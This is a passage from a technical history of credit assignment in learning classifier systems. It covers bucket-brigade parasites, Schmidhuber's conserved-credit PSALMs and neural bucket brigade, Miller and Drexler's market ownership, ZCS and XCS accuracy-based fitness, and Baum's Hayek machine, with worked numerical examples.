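New rules can also break a chain, even if no rule is deleted. A designer may base the starting strength of offspring on the strength of their parents. Suppose a new rule starts at 500 and competes with a middle rule in the chain that has reached only 125. If no other rule responds to the new rule's message, the new rule earns nothing and loses a tenth of its strength each time it wins. It still wins 14 auctions before its strength drops below 125, and each time the chain fails to reach the reward. Its bids, which start at 50, go to the rule before it, which gains strength even though the chain isn't reaching the reward.

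The newcomer loses strength throughout, so it is not a parasite in the usual sense. Holland's argument that unprofitable rules eventually stop competing is correct here, but other rules in the chain may already be gone by then.

In *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems*, Wilson and Goldberg (1989) concluded that chains were hard to learn and maintain when the bucket brigade ran together with an evolutionary procedure. They also faulted bidding and payment schemes for letting overgeneral rules flourish and for keeping layered sets of general and specific rules from forming. Their diagnosis and suggestions covered more than parasites. One suggestion was to let rules join into corporations that reproduce together.

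The payments themselves may cause part of the instability. Justin Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, analysed the bucket brigade as an economist would and argued that its rules are indifferent to risk. In the long run a rule bids its whole average income, however much that income varies, so it builds up no margin against a run of bad luck. Smith argues that this makes long chains and layered sets of rules unstable. He also finds that price changes fade drastically as they pass down a chain.

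This fading can be strong in the eight-rule chain even without his full model. If the reward rises and falls smoothly between 50 and 150 in a cycle of 50 episodes, the last rule's strength swings between about 680 and 1,320, while the first rule's swings between about 985 and 1,015. This protects the first rule from short-term noise, but its strength also hardly reflects real changes in the reward.

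Robert E. Smith studied parasites that arise when rules use the message list as memory. Holland had relied on the consuming rule to check the environment before it pays, but a rule that depends on an earlier letter can't do this, because the letter is gone and only the message remains.

Suppose the letter B follows A or C equally often, and the right prediction after B depends on which of them came before it. An accurate memory rule posts "it was A" only after A. A consumer reads that message when B appears, makes the prediction that is right after A, and earns 100. A parasite posts "it was A" after both letters. If the system has no competing rule for C yet, the consumer now acts every time and is right only half the time, so its average income is 50 and its bid settles at 50.

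After A, the honest rule and the parasite split that bid, 25 each. After C, the parasite collects all 50. If each rule bids a tenth of its strength, the honest rule's strength settles at 250 and the parasite's at 375. Without the parasite, the honest rule's strength would have settled at 1,000. A genetic algorithm that picks parents in proportion to strength would choose the parasite one and a half times as often as the honest rule, which remembers correctly.

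## Proposals for conserved credit and ownership, 1987 to 1989

Taxes change how fast a rule loses strength, and profit sharing changes when the system rewards it. Two proposals from the late 1980s instead changed what agents in the economy were allowed to do. Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student at the Technical University of Munich, barred agents from creating credit. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, who wanted to organise software as a market, required the owner's consent for every transfer.

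### Conserved credit in PSALMs

In Holland's systems, strength can enter without any reward. For example, the system can simply assign each new rule a starting strength. The new rule that broke into a half-formed chain started at 500 and had passed about 386 to the rule before it by the time its strength fell below its rival's. If the system had created that 500, none of it came from reward.

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) proposed a family of learning programs called PSALMs (Prototypical Self-referential Associating Learning Mechanisms). The thesis lists both the bucket brigade and Eurisko among its keywords. As in Holland's systems, agents bid for the right to act, and winners may receive a reward from the environment. As in Eurisko, agents can also act on one another. According to Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in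 *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, the available actions include building, connecting and modifying agents, and transferring credit between them. Schmidhuber wanted the agents to learn how to assign credit, whereas Holland had fixed the method in advance.

Agents with that much freedom could easily have claimed credit for others' discoveries, as Eurisko's heuristic H59 did. PSALMs prevent this by conserving total credit, which changes only when the environment gives a reward or the agents consume some. Kwee and colleagues call PSALMs the first systems to enforce this constraint, and say that its absence may cause inflation in Holland's economy.

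When credit is conserved, a newcomer's initial 500 must come from existing agents, so an agent that keeps financing useless offspring runs out of money. A bad newcomer can still break the chain before that happens.

Conservation also doesn't prevent theft. If one agent's action moves 50 from another agent's account to its own, the total stays the same. Kwee and colleagues acknowledge that agents in PSALM3, one version of the design, could steal money and use it for a while without helping the system. They report no experiments with PSALMs, so it isn't clear how often this happened in practice.

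A parasite can also gain credit without stealing it. When the parasite at the lever and the honest supplier split the consumer's payment, the accounts balance exactly.

### Connection weights as money

Schmidhuber next applied the principle to neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another. *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (Schmidhuber, 1989) introduced the "neural bucket brigade", in which connections transfer weight to one another as if it were a substance.

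Apart from the inputs, the units belong to small competing groups. At each time step, every unit adds up the weights of its connections from units that were active one step earlier. The unit with the largest total in its group becomes active and the others stay off. The contribution of the connection from unit i to unit j is

c(i, j, t) = x(i, t−1) × w(i, j, t−1)

where w is the weight and x is 1 for an active unit and 0 otherwise. The sum of all contributions to j is net(j, t). Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, gives the weight change for an active unit as

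Δw(i, j, t) = −λ × c(i, j, t) + [c(i, j, t−1) / net(j, t−1)] × λ × Σ c(j, k, t) + η × c(i, j, t)

The first term is what the connection pays for helping to activate j. The second is its income from the connections that lead out of j, summed over the units k that have just become active. Connections into j share this income in proportion to their contributions. The third is the environment's reward, which applies only if j is an output unit and its action earns a reward. Both λ and η were 0.005 in all the 1989 experiments.

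Suppose two connections, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, activate a hidden unit (one between the inputs and the outputs), which activates an output unit through a connection of weight 1. That last connection gives up 0.005 of its weight, passing 0.003 to the first connection and 0.002 to the second, which is exactly what each lost by activating the hidden unit. If the output is correct, the last connection gets its 0.005 back as reward, and all three weights stay the same. If the output is wrong, the last connection's weight falls to 0.995. Weight enters the network only as reward and leaves only through the input units, which have no incoming connections to receive it.

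The shares depend on the size of a contribution, regardless of its usefulness. Schmidhuber's networks included a unit that was always on. If the connection of weight 0.4 came from that unit, it would still receive 40 per cent of the payment, even though a constant signal carries no information about the input.

### Stable and unstable solutions

Schmidhuber's main test was the XOR problem, in which a network has to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Direct connections from inputs to outputs can't solve it, so credit has to reach the hidden units. The network found a solution after an average of 619 presentations, or about 155 for each of the four input patterns. Most of these solutions were brittle, and as few as five more rounds of training could spoil them. Schmidhuber therefore also measured how long the network took to give 100 correct answers in a row. He switched learning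 off for each test and back on for the training presentation that followed.

In the encoding task, the network had to reproduce each of eight patterns after passing it through a few pairs of hidden units. Three pairs have exactly eight possible states, so each pattern needed its own state. Training also gave the network more help in this task, because it strengthened connections to the right output even when the wrong one had won.

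| Task | Presentations per pattern, first solution | Presentations per pattern, stable solution |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, three hidden units | 155 | 674 |
| XOR, two hidden units | 160 | None |
| XOR, two hidden pairs, no direct connections | 263 (8 of 10 runs) | 911 (8 of 10 runs) |
| Encoding, three hidden pairs | 1,364 | None |
| Encoding, four hidden pairs | Not reported | 2,460 |

Two other tasks involved time. In nine runs out of ten, a network learned to tell whether a point of light was moving left or right across five sensors, after an average of 223 training cycles for each direction. Another learned to switch two outputs on alternately in under 30 time steps when the training procedure supplied the correct previous output, but it didn't learn reliably without that help.

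In the 1990 paper, Schmidhuber compared the method with back-propagation, the standard way of training neural networks, which sends error signals backwards through the network. The two methods needed a similar number of training cycles to find some solution to XOR, but back-propagation seemed about ten times faster on encoding. Schmidhuber claimed the advantage that each connection in his method needs only information from its neighbours and the last two time steps, which he thought made the method more plausible as a model of the brain.

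Schmidhuber traced the instability to connections that lead to losing units. Competing units often had almost equal totals, and a loser's connections kept their weights. If training on a second pattern then strengthened the loser slightly, it could start winning on the first pattern, where it was wrong. This resembles the problem of idle strength in Holland's systems. Conservation does not solve it, because weight left on a loser's connections still counts towards the conserved total.

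An undated reproduction, cybertronai's *nbb-xor*, shows how small the differences between competitors can be. In the run it describes in detail, the weights started near 1, but the largest input weight had fallen to about 0.033 by the time the network solved XOR. One hidden unit favored one output over the other by only about 0.00001. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded within 5,000 presentations, averaging 3,012, about five times Schmidhuber's figure. The reproduction seems to omit the direct input-to-output connections in Schmidhuber's first network, which may explain part of the gap.

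These experiments show that a learning system can run on conserved credit, but they don't test conservation under the conditions where Holland's systems had the most trouble. The number of connections was fixed, so no new connections brought extra credit into the system. In the XOR and encoding networks, credit also only had to pass back through two layers of connections.

### Predators and traders

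Theft can occur even in a system that conserves resources. Animals, for example, can't create energy, so they take it from plants or from one another. Miller and Drexler used this example in 1988 to argue that a system's basic rules determine which strategies survive in it. Where taking by force is possible, predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armour. In this contest, the prey lose more than the predators gain. Plants waste resources too, as when trees grow tall trunks mainly to avoid being shaded by other trees.

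In Miller and Drexler's idealised market, an owner can lose something only by agreeing to transfer it. An agent that wants another's goods has to offer something the owner values more. Sellers therefore look for buyers, unlike prey, which avoids predators. Sellers still compete, but they do so by offering better trades.

Buyers can make bad purchases even when they trade voluntarily. To show what happens to cheats, Miller and Drexler simulated a population playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. "Suckers" always cooperated, "con men" always cheated, and a third group played tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. Over 200 moves, a con man scores 1,000 against a sucker but only 204 against a tit-for-tat player, while two tit-for-tat players score 600 each. The con men multiplied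 while suckers were plentiful, then died out as suckers became scarce.

Miller and Drexler expected markets to favour honest producers and wary consumers for similar reasons. The rule that checks that the lever is within reach before it pulls is a wary consumer in this sense, while the overgeneral version, which pays for every "pull" message, is a careless one. Wariness spreads only if a wary consumer appears and has time to outcompete the careless one, which in a classifier system depends on the genetic algorithm.

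### Payment for Eurisko's heuristics

Miller and Drexler thought Eurisko's main fault was that its heuristics could assign value, and so get computing time, without giving anything up. They also compared the computer's time to common land, because no heuristic owned it or had to buy it, and nearly all the loss from one heuristic's use fell on the others.

They doubted that banning self-reward would be enough. A heuristic that receives high ratings from another gains if it can pass some of its extra resources back, because the heuristic that rates it highly then has more influence. Lenat's protected code could prevent such kickbacks only if it contained every heuristic that assigned ratings, and then none of those heuristics could improve.

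Their alternative was to make heuristics pay for computing time and for one another's services in a currency that none of them could create. For example, ten heuristics might start with 100 units each and do nothing except pay one another. If each also owes 1 unit per step for computing time, the group's total falls from 1,000 to zero in 100 steps, however the members divide the money. No one has to identify the group as parasitic, because it survives only if someone outside keeps paying it.

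New money would come from users, who would pay only for finished results. A heuristic that created another would earn royalties whenever the new one was used, and several creators could agree in advance how to split them. Heuristics that judged other heuristics could then evolve too, because poor judgements would cost them money.

Miller and Drexler admitted that a productive agent might unknowingly support an unproductive one, and relied on competition to reduce the problem. Competition may fail against the parasite at the lever, which never goes broke because its income comes from a solvent consumer that earns a real reward.

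### Encapsulation as ownership

Software can make theft impossible through encapsulation, whereas the law in human markets punishes it after the event. An object, a self-contained piece of a program, keeps its data private and communicates with other objects only by messages. If an account is an object, other objects have no instruction that can change its balance directly. They can only send a request, which the account's own code accepts or rejects. The programming language or the operating system enforces this restriction.

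In a companion paper, *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler trace the technique to a problem that arose as programs grew, when one part would change shared data in ways another part did not expect. Programmers responded by giving each object data that only it could change. Miller and Drexler argue that computer science thereby "reinvented the notion of property rights". They wanted to extend the protection from data to the right to communicate with an object, and then to computing time and memory. Objects would pay for what they used and could sell what they didn't need.

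Encapsulation would have stopped H59 if it had allowed only Eurisko's own machinery to write a heuristic's name into the creator slot. It would also stop theft in PSALM3 if an agent could transfer only its own credit. But PSALM3's agents were supposed to modify one another, so a designer would have to decide which changes need the consent of the agent being modified.

*Markets and Computation* warns that for very small objects, the overhead of accounting can outweigh the benefit of trading, and predicts that such objects will combine into "firms" with simple rules for dividing income. Classifier rules are very small objects, and Wilson and Goldberg similarly suggested that rules form corporations.

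### Deciding what a rule owns

Miller and Drexler left open how a system with ownership would handle fraud, monopolies, economic fluctuations and public goods, and they called many of their conclusions hypotheses to test. A system can enforce encapsulation with a local check on who may change what, but to detect fraud in general it would have to understand every promise that one object can make to another.

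To protect against one kind of fraud, they proposed that an object could attach an unforgeable trademark to its products, so that buyers knew whose they were. Holland's messages have no trademarks, so the parasite at the lever can post an exact copy of the honest supplier's "pull". With trademarks, a consumer could respond only to the honest supplier's messages, but it would first have to learn which supplier to trust.

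Public goods benefit agents whether or not they have paid for them. Miller and Drexler thought these would matter less in software, and wrote that no one had yet proposed a strong example. Holland's robot example comes close, because when the honest supplier moves the robot to the lever, the parasite's message also becomes valuable, and the parasite pays the supplier nothing for this.

Rules in Holland's system already own their strength, in the sense that no other rule can alter it, but the honest supplier does not own the situation it has created. If it alone had the right to payment for bringing the robot to the lever, its strength would settle at 1,000 instead of 500, and the parasite would lose its bid every time the two acted together. But assigning that right raises the credit assignment problem again, because the system would have to identify which rule moved the robot.

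A system can avoid the question by letting only one rule act at a time. That rule owns the right to act until it sells the right to the next rule. This prevents a parasitic rule from collecting money by acting alongside a useful one, but it gives up the parallel action that Holland wanted. Eric Baum later combined this form of ownership with conserved money in his Hayek machine.

Allowing only one owner at a time does not guarantee that the buyer gets something useful. In Westerdale's example, rule b pays the useless rule h, even though only one rule acts at each step and no money is created.

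## Changing which rules reproduce, 1989 to 2003

Many classifier-system researchers left ownership unchanged and dealt directly with overgeneral rules such as Westerdale's b, which pays for situations it can't use. Their main fix was to breed rules according to how accurately each rule predicted its income, instead of how large that income was.

According to Bull, Lashon Booker gave each rule a measure of how much its reward varied in 1989. When too many of the rules matching an input had inconsistent records, Booker's system made the consistent ones more likely to breed. In 1991 Frey and Slate, who were working on letter recognition, bred rules by the share of their bids that were correct. Their system performed about as well as a similar strength-based one, but they found it easier to tune. Stewart Wilson went furthest in 1995 with XCS, a year after he published ZCS, a simpler system that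 still bred rules by strength.

### ZCS

ZCS stands for "zeroth-level classifier system". Wilson left out the message list, so a rule's condition matches only the current sensor input and its action is a move in the environment. On each step, the rules that match the input form the match set. ZCS adds up the strength behind each recommended action and picks an action by a lottery weighted by these totals. The rules that recommended it form the action set, and only they collect payment. The action set's total strength S changes by

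ΔS = β × (reward + γ × S_next − S)

where S_next is the total strength of the action set on the following step, β sets the speed of learning and γ is a discount below 1. The members share the income equally.

Unlike Holland's payments, the discount favours short routes. With a reward of 1,000 and a γ of 0.71, the last action set before the reward settles at 1,000, the one before it at 710 and the first in a ten-step route at 46.

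Parent rules give half their strength to their offspring, so breeding creates no strength. But if no rule matches an input, or the matching rules are too weak, ZCS makes a new rule with a random action and the average strength of the population. ZCS doesn't take this strength from other rules, so the system doesn't conserve total strength.

### Memory and long corridors

In *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, Cliff and Ross (1995) rebuilt ZCS and reproduced Wilson's results with a simulated animal looking for food on a grid. They then added a memory of one or two bits, as Wilson had suggested, which rules could match and change.

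One maze contained two cells that looked the same to the animal's sensors but needed opposite moves. With one digit of memory, ZCS learned routes close to the shortest. Without memory, it learned to choose between the two moves with almost equal probability, which was slower but still much better than wandering at random. A larger maze, with four cells that looked alike, required two digits. Given only one, ZCS learned long detours that set the digit correctly before the animal reached an ambiguous cell.

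Cliff and Ross doubted that this kind of memory would scale. Each extra digit triples the number of possible combined actions, because a rule can set the digit to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. With eight digits there are 59,049 combinations, so a population of 400 rules can contain fewer than 1 per cent of them.

A more serious problem was that performance sometimes collapsed after the system had learned a maze well, even when it had enough memory. One possible explanation was bad luck, since where cells look alike, a poor move can be rewarded several times in a row and displace a better one. To rule this out, Cliff and Ross built a winding corridor of 18 cells with food at one end. Every cell looked different, and only one move from each brought the animal closer to the food. Even plain ZCS, without the memory, could not learn the corridor reliably.

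They then tried shorter corridors. With six cells, ZCS learned quickly and stayed stable. Brief failures appeared at nine cells and became more severe in longer corridors. With 12 or more cells, ZCS at times performed worse than random wandering, and one run with 13 cells stayed that bad for about 500 trials. Adding memory made the results worse. Similar collapses occurred in a simulated world with continuous space, so the grid was not the cause.

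Cliff and Ross traced the failures to two effects that reinforced each other. In one, rules for cells near the food multiplied at the expense of the rest. In a 14-cell corridor with random starting points, the animal passes through the cell next to the food on every trial but visits the farthest cell on only one trial in 14. The discount also makes the reward that reaches rules for the farthest cell about 85 times smaller than the reward for rules next to the food. Rules for the farthest cell are therefore weak, and the genetic algorithm tends to delete them to make room for more rules near the food. If the last rule for a distant cell disappears, ZCS has to create a new one by guessing among eight moves, seven of which are wrong. It repeats a wrong guess until the new rule has lost enough strength.

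The other effect came from overgeneral rules. The right move is south in the second cell from the food and north in the seventh. The sensor readings in the two cells differ in only four of their sixteen digits, so a rule that ignores those four and recommends south applies in both.

Under the payment formula, moving south is worth 710 in the second cell but only about 65 in the seventh, where it takes the animal farther from the food. Moving north in the seventh cell is worth 128. If the overgeneral rule, which always moves south, acts equally often in both cells and shares its income with no other rule, it averages about 387, three times the value of the correct rule in the seventh cell. With β at 0.2, it must make eight wrong moves there before its strength drops below 128. A single success in the second cell then lifts it to about 237, making it stronger than the correct rule again. Marco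 Dorigo called rules of this kind oscillating classifiers.

Cliff and Ross also trained ZCS on a four-cell corridor and then put the animal in the 18-cell one. Rules learned in the first four cells strongly recommended wrong moves in eight of the fourteen cells the system had not been trained on.

### Income from good states

Suppose an overgeneral rule, O, recommends the same action in two states that occur equally often. It earns 1,000 in the first and 100 in the second, so its strength settles at the average, 550. Another rule applies only in the second state, where it recommends a better action and always earns 300. If bids are proportional to strength, O outbids it there. The system then earns 1,100 from one visit to each state instead of a possible 1,300.

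Tim Kovacs, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, called such rules strong overgenerals, meaning overgeneral rules that are stronger than a correct competitor. They depend on right actions earning different amounts in different states. If every right action earned 1,000 and every wrong one nothing, O would average 500 and lose to the correct rule. The long-run strengths in Holland's chains were equal, but the discount Wilson used in ZCS to prevent detours makes each step worth less than the next, and these unequal payoffs make strong overgenerals possible.

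In 1999, the economists Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig described a related problem, which they called good-state bias. They showed that people who rank rules of thumb by average past payoff can come to prefer a rule that applies only in good states. A rule for a cell beside the food benefits from the same bias, since most of its income reflects where it acts. The income Rule O earns in a good state also lets it win auctions in a bad one.

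Whether O is a parasite depends on the other rules in the population. If a third rule could earn the 1,000 in the first state without O, then O would be a parasite by the definition used so far, because without it the system would lose nothing in the first state and gain 200 on every visit to the second. If O is the only rule that can earn the 1,000, the system is better off with it, despite its mistakes. In both cases, O receives exactly what its own actions earn from the environment, whereas the parasite at the lever collects payment for another rule's work. The harm O does comes from averaging its payments into one number.

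### Fitness from accuracy

XCS gives each rule three numbers in place of strength. The prediction p estimates the payment that follows when the rule's action is taken, the error ε records how far off that estimate usually is, and the fitness F controls breeding. Let P be the actual payment, which consists of the reward plus the discounted value of the best prediction on the next step. XCS updates every rule in the action set as follows:

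1. Error: ε ← ε + β × (|P − p| − ε)
2. Prediction: p ← p + β × (P − p)
3. Accuracy: κ = 1 if ε is below a tolerance ε₀, and otherwise κ = α × (ε / ε₀)^(−ν)
4. Relative accuracy: κ′ = κ / (the sum of κ over the action set)
5. Fitness: F ← F + β × (κ′ − F)

For a rule's first few updates, the last step uses a plain average of κ′ instead.

Rule O's prediction settles around 550, but the actual payment is 1,000 in one state and 100 in the other, so its error is about 450. With a tolerance of 10, an α of 0.1 and a ν of 5, its accuracy is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A rule that always predicts its payment correctly has an accuracy of 1, whether the payment is 1,000 or 100. When O shares an action set with such a rule, O's relative accuracy is practically zero, so it almost never becomes a parent.

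Fitness also affects the choice of action. XCS predicts the value of each action by taking a fitness-weighted average of the predictions of the rules that recommend it. If an accurate rule predicts 100 for O's action in the second state, O's prediction of 550 hardly changes the average, and XCS ranks the action worth 300 higher.

*Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins* (Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, 2011) explains why Wilson changed the accuracy formula twice. His first, unpublished version gave every rule outside the tolerance the same low accuracy. That gave the genetic algorithm little help in improving a bad rule, so the 1995 paper used an exponential curve. By 1998 he had switched to the power formula in step 3. The table compares the three formulas, with a tolerance of 10 and an exponential curve that falls to 0.1 at twice the tolerance.

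| Error | Step | Exponential | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0031 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The last change, which came from Wilson's work on long sequences, replaced the exponential accuracy curve with the power formula. Far from the reward, predictions and their errors are both small, and the exponential curve barely separated two small errors, even when one was twice the other. Under the power formula with ν at 5, doubling an error that is already above the tolerance always divides accuracy by 32.

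The steepness matters a great deal. Kovacs and colleagues discuss UCS, a relative of XCS for tasks where a teacher supplies the right answer. A rule's fitness in UCS is its share of correct answers raised to the power ν. On one standard test, UCS did no better than its random starting population with ν at 5, but reached 100 per cent on the training data with ν at 10 or more. A rule that is right nine times in ten has a fitness of 0.59 when ν is 5 and 0.35 when ν is 10, against 1 for a perfect rule.

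### Breeding within a set

Accuracy alone would favour very specific rules, since a rule that matches only one input can easily predict its reward. XCS counters this by choosing parents from rules that apply together, an idea Booker introduced in the 1980s. XCS at first chose both parents from the match set, but Wilson moved the choice to the action set in 1998. Bull (2014) reports in *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems* that, on two simple tasks, this move made no significant difference to performance but left the system with fewer distinct rules.

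A rule that matches more inputs belongs to more action sets and has more chances to breed, so if two rules are equally accurate, the more general one tends to replace the other. A rule that is too general also gets more chances, but its low accuracy stops it from breeding. The effect of generality can be large. Bull's history gives a formula for it, which implies that when the average rule in a random population fixes two thirds of its positions, the average rule in an action set fixes only half.

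Breeding within a set also helps rules in states with low rewards. The rule that earns 300 no longer competes with rules that earn 1,000 elsewhere for the chance to reproduce. XCS deletes rules from the whole population, but is more likely to delete those in crowded sets, which keeps the sets roughly equal in size. In the corridor, this should protect the few rules that apply far from the food.

Wilson tested XCS on a maze and on the multiplexer, a puzzle in which some digits of the input give the position of the digit that is the answer. Later studies found that XCS could solve several well-known test problems optimally. In his 2014 paper, Bull used a simplified version of XCS on a 20-digit multiplexer. With 2,000 rules, it reached optimal performance after about 60,000 trials, and its rules were nearly as general as the puzzle allows.

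### Overgeneral rules that XCS can miss

XCS measures a rule's accuracy relative to the other rules in the set, so an inaccurate rule with no competitors still gets high fitness. Lanzi, at the Politecnico di Milano, points out that such rules may therefore reproduce and reduce performance. Suppose O is the only rule that recommends its action in the second state. Its relative accuracy there is 1, and XCS predicts a reward of 550 for that action, so it again rejects the action worth 300. To avoid this mistake, XCS needs an accurate rule that predicts a reward of 100 for the bad action. XCS finds such rules by choosing actions at random on about half its trials, and they take up room in the population.

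An overgeneral rule can also pass as accurate if it is rarely wrong. If q is the share of O's uses that fall in the second state, its average error in the long run is

2 × q × (1 − q) × 900

This gives an average error of 450 when both states are equally common, and about 9 when the second state comes up once in 200 uses. With a tolerance of 10, O then usually counts as fully accurate, although it chooses the wrong action every time the second state occurs.

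Bull found that uneven experience caused trouble in the multiplexer too. When one answer came up four times as often as the other during training, his simplified XCS could not handle the imbalance, but a version whose rules kept a separate prediction and error for each action could.

A third gap appears at the far end of a corridor. In the fourteenth cell, the right move is worth about 12, and walking into an obstacle is still worth about 8 because the animal can reach the food afterwards. XCS can't separate the two with a tolerance of 10. A designer can lower the tolerance, but XCS will then also generalise less where the difference is harmless.

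### Fitness sharing

Others defended breeding rules according to their income. In 2002, Bull and Hurst showed that ZCS could perform optimally on several well-known test problems, including Cliff and Ross's corridor, though it was particularly sensitive to some of its settings. Much of the criticism of income-based fitness had rested on results with Wilson's original settings.

ZCS counters overgeneral rules through fitness sharing, in which the rules in an action set split its income. Suppose three accurate rules join O in the first state and recommend the same action. The four rules split the reward of 1,000, so each gets 250. If O also acts in the second state, it averages 175. Even if it stops acting there, its strength can't rise above 250, so it can no longer outbid the rule that earns 300. The three accurate rules, at 250 each, also breed more often than O does at 175.

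This works only if accurate rules appear and multiply before O fills the first state with copies of itself. Four copies of O would have a combined strength of 550, the same as the single rule had. The outcome could therefore depend on how quickly the genetic algorithm runs compared with the payments, which fits the finding that ZCS is sensitive to its settings.

Accuracy also has a weakness when rewards are noisy. If the best action in a state yields a reward of 0 or 1,000 at random, even a rule that applies only in that state has an error of 500, slightly more than O's. Stone and Bull reported in 2005 that ZCS outperformed XCS on some classes of noisy problem. Combining the two methods isn't straightforward, because breeding only within sets can disrupt fitness sharing.

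### Memory without messages

XCS is stable, but like ZCS it has no internal message list and therefore no memory, as lecture slides from Monash University note. It can only react to the current input. If two states look identical and the same action earns a reward of 1,000 in one and nothing in the other, no rule can predict the reward.

This also limits what XCS can do about Westerdale's rule b. If the sensors can distinguish the situation that d produces from the one that h produces, XCS can replace b with two accurate rules, one for each. Otherwise, every rule that applies in those situations will be as inaccurate as b.

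Removing messages also removed the parasites that depended on them, so the success of XCS is not evidence that accuracy would control such parasites in a system with messages. Under full payment, for example, the idle rule D would get as high an accuracy score as C, whose action earns the reward.

Later researchers restored some memory in other ways. Lanzi and Wilson gave XCS a register like the one Cliff and Ross had tested, and by 2000 they had shown that XCS could then solve mazes in which some cells looked alike. Tomlinson and Bull adopted Wilson and Goldberg's idea of corporations, which are groups of linked rules that reproduce together. A link can serve as memory because it records which rule should follow another, even when the current input is ambiguous. In his history, Bull reports "some success" with this approach in XCS.

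Corporations also make chains less fragile. The eight-rule chain whose rules each faced a 1 per cent risk of deletion per episode had almost no chance of lasting until its first rule gained strength. If the system links the eight rules and keeps or deletes them as a unit, at the same risk per episode, that chance rises to 46 per cent. Early rules also no longer need to be strong themselves to reproduce.

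The links also protect idle members. If D joins a corporation with A, B and C, it reproduces whenever they do. A corporation without D would earn the same reward, so selection between corporations would do little to remove D unless the extra rule lowered the corporation's fitness.

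## The rules of Baum's Hayek machine, 1996 to 2000

While XCS changed which rules reproduce, Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, kept the idea of a market and changed what its members could own. In his Hayek machine, one program at a time owns everything for sale, and no program can create money. The machine is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people.

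*Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) claimed that the machine's prices come to estimate the future reward from using a given program, that they ensure the program with the highest estimate acts next, and that they let a newcomer enter only if its expected return is higher than that of its direct competitors. Baum and his colleague Igor Durdanovic built several versions, which differed mainly in the language of the programs. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes the third, Hayek3, and the reasoning behind its rules.

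### Shared reward as common land

Baum first blames the problems of Holland's systems on having many rules active at once. When a reward arrives, it doesn't clearly belong to any one rule, so the system usually divides it among the active rules. A rule can then profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action makes the reward smaller. Baum and Durdanovic call this a tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's 1968 term for the overuse of shared pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but shares the damage to the grass with every other herder.

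Suppose one rule earns a reward of 100 by itself. A second rule becomes active at the same time and interferes, which cuts the reward to 80. The two rules share it equally, so the second rule gains 40, the first loses 60, and the system as a whole loses 20. If rules bid a tenth of their strength, the second rule's strength settles at 400, enough for it to survive and reproduce.

More rules of the same kind can follow. In this table, each one cuts the reward by another 20.

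| Harmful rules | Reward | Share of each active rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth harmful rule still gains 4 by joining, although only a fifth of the reward is left. The incentive to join would be stronger if every active rule were paid in full, as in CFS-C, because the first harmful rule would then collect 80.

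Baum and Durdanovic conclude that such a system can't divide its problem among its members. Even if the rules reached the arrangement that earned the most for the system, that arrangement wouldn't last, because some rule could gain by disrupting it. Baum and Durdanovic make the same criticism of Eurisko and of Tierra, a simulated ecology of self-copying programs. Citing Miller and Drexler, they adopt a remedy in which everything has an owner, trade is voluntary and money is conserved.

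### One owner at a time

A Hayek3 agent is a computer program with an account, and the balance is its wealth. The system gives the agents a problem, such as a set of coloured blocks to rearrange, and holds a series of auctions until they solve it or run out of moves. Each auction sells the whole world, meaning the right to act on it, to collect any reward it pays and to sell it again. One auction goes as follows:

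1. Each agent runs its program on a copy of the current world. The program works out a sequence of actions and returns a number, which serves as an estimate of the value of the state those actions would reach.
2. The agent bids this number or its wealth, whichever is lower.
3. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction.
4. The winner carries out its actions on the real world and collects any reward.
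5. When the next auction ends, it also collects the new winner's bid.

The first auction has no previous winner, so the first bid leaves the economy.

Holland tied a rule's bid to its strength, but Hayek separates bids from wealth. An agent with wealth of 5,000 can bid 3 for a state that looks unpromising and 90 for one that looks good. Kwee and colleagues list this separation among the features that make Hayek more stable than the bucket brigade.

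The current owner can refuse to sell because it also bids in the next auction. If its bid is the highest, it pays itself and keeps the world at no cost, so an owner that bids 90 can't lose the world to an offer of 80. This is voluntary trade in a limited sense, because the owner's program doesn't evaluate offers. It only returns a bid, which also serves as its minimum price. An owner can also be forced to sell because it lacks money. With a wealth of 50, it can't outbid an offer of 51, even if it could earn 90 by acting again.

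This protection requires selling to the highest bidder. In a weighted lottery like the one in ZCS, a rival that bids 5 against an owner's 95 wins one auction in twenty and pays 5. Suppose the rival's action leads to a reward of 80, and the owner's would have led to 100. The rival profits by 75 from taking something the owner would not have sold for 5, and the system loses 20. Baum and Durdanovic therefore count the lottery as a violation of property rights.

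### Starting capital, taxes and removal

Hayek3 starts without money. A hand-written agent called Seed has no wealth and never bids, but creates other agents from random code. These agents also start with nothing, so they can only bid zero, and they can create further agents freely. Eventually one of them happens to solve an easy problem, and its reward is the first money in the economy. From then on, an existing agent has to give each new agent starting capital equal to the largest reward.

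If the largest reward is 200, for example, each newcomer starts with 200. This is enough to cover any sensible bid, so a lack of money should rarely decide an auction. An agent whose wealth exceeds ten times the starting capital, here 2,000, creates a mutated copy of itself at each auction and gives the copy 200 from its own account. The copy pays its creator a tenth of any profit plus a small constant sum. Baum and Durdanovic found that varying this share from zero to a quarter had little effect on performance.

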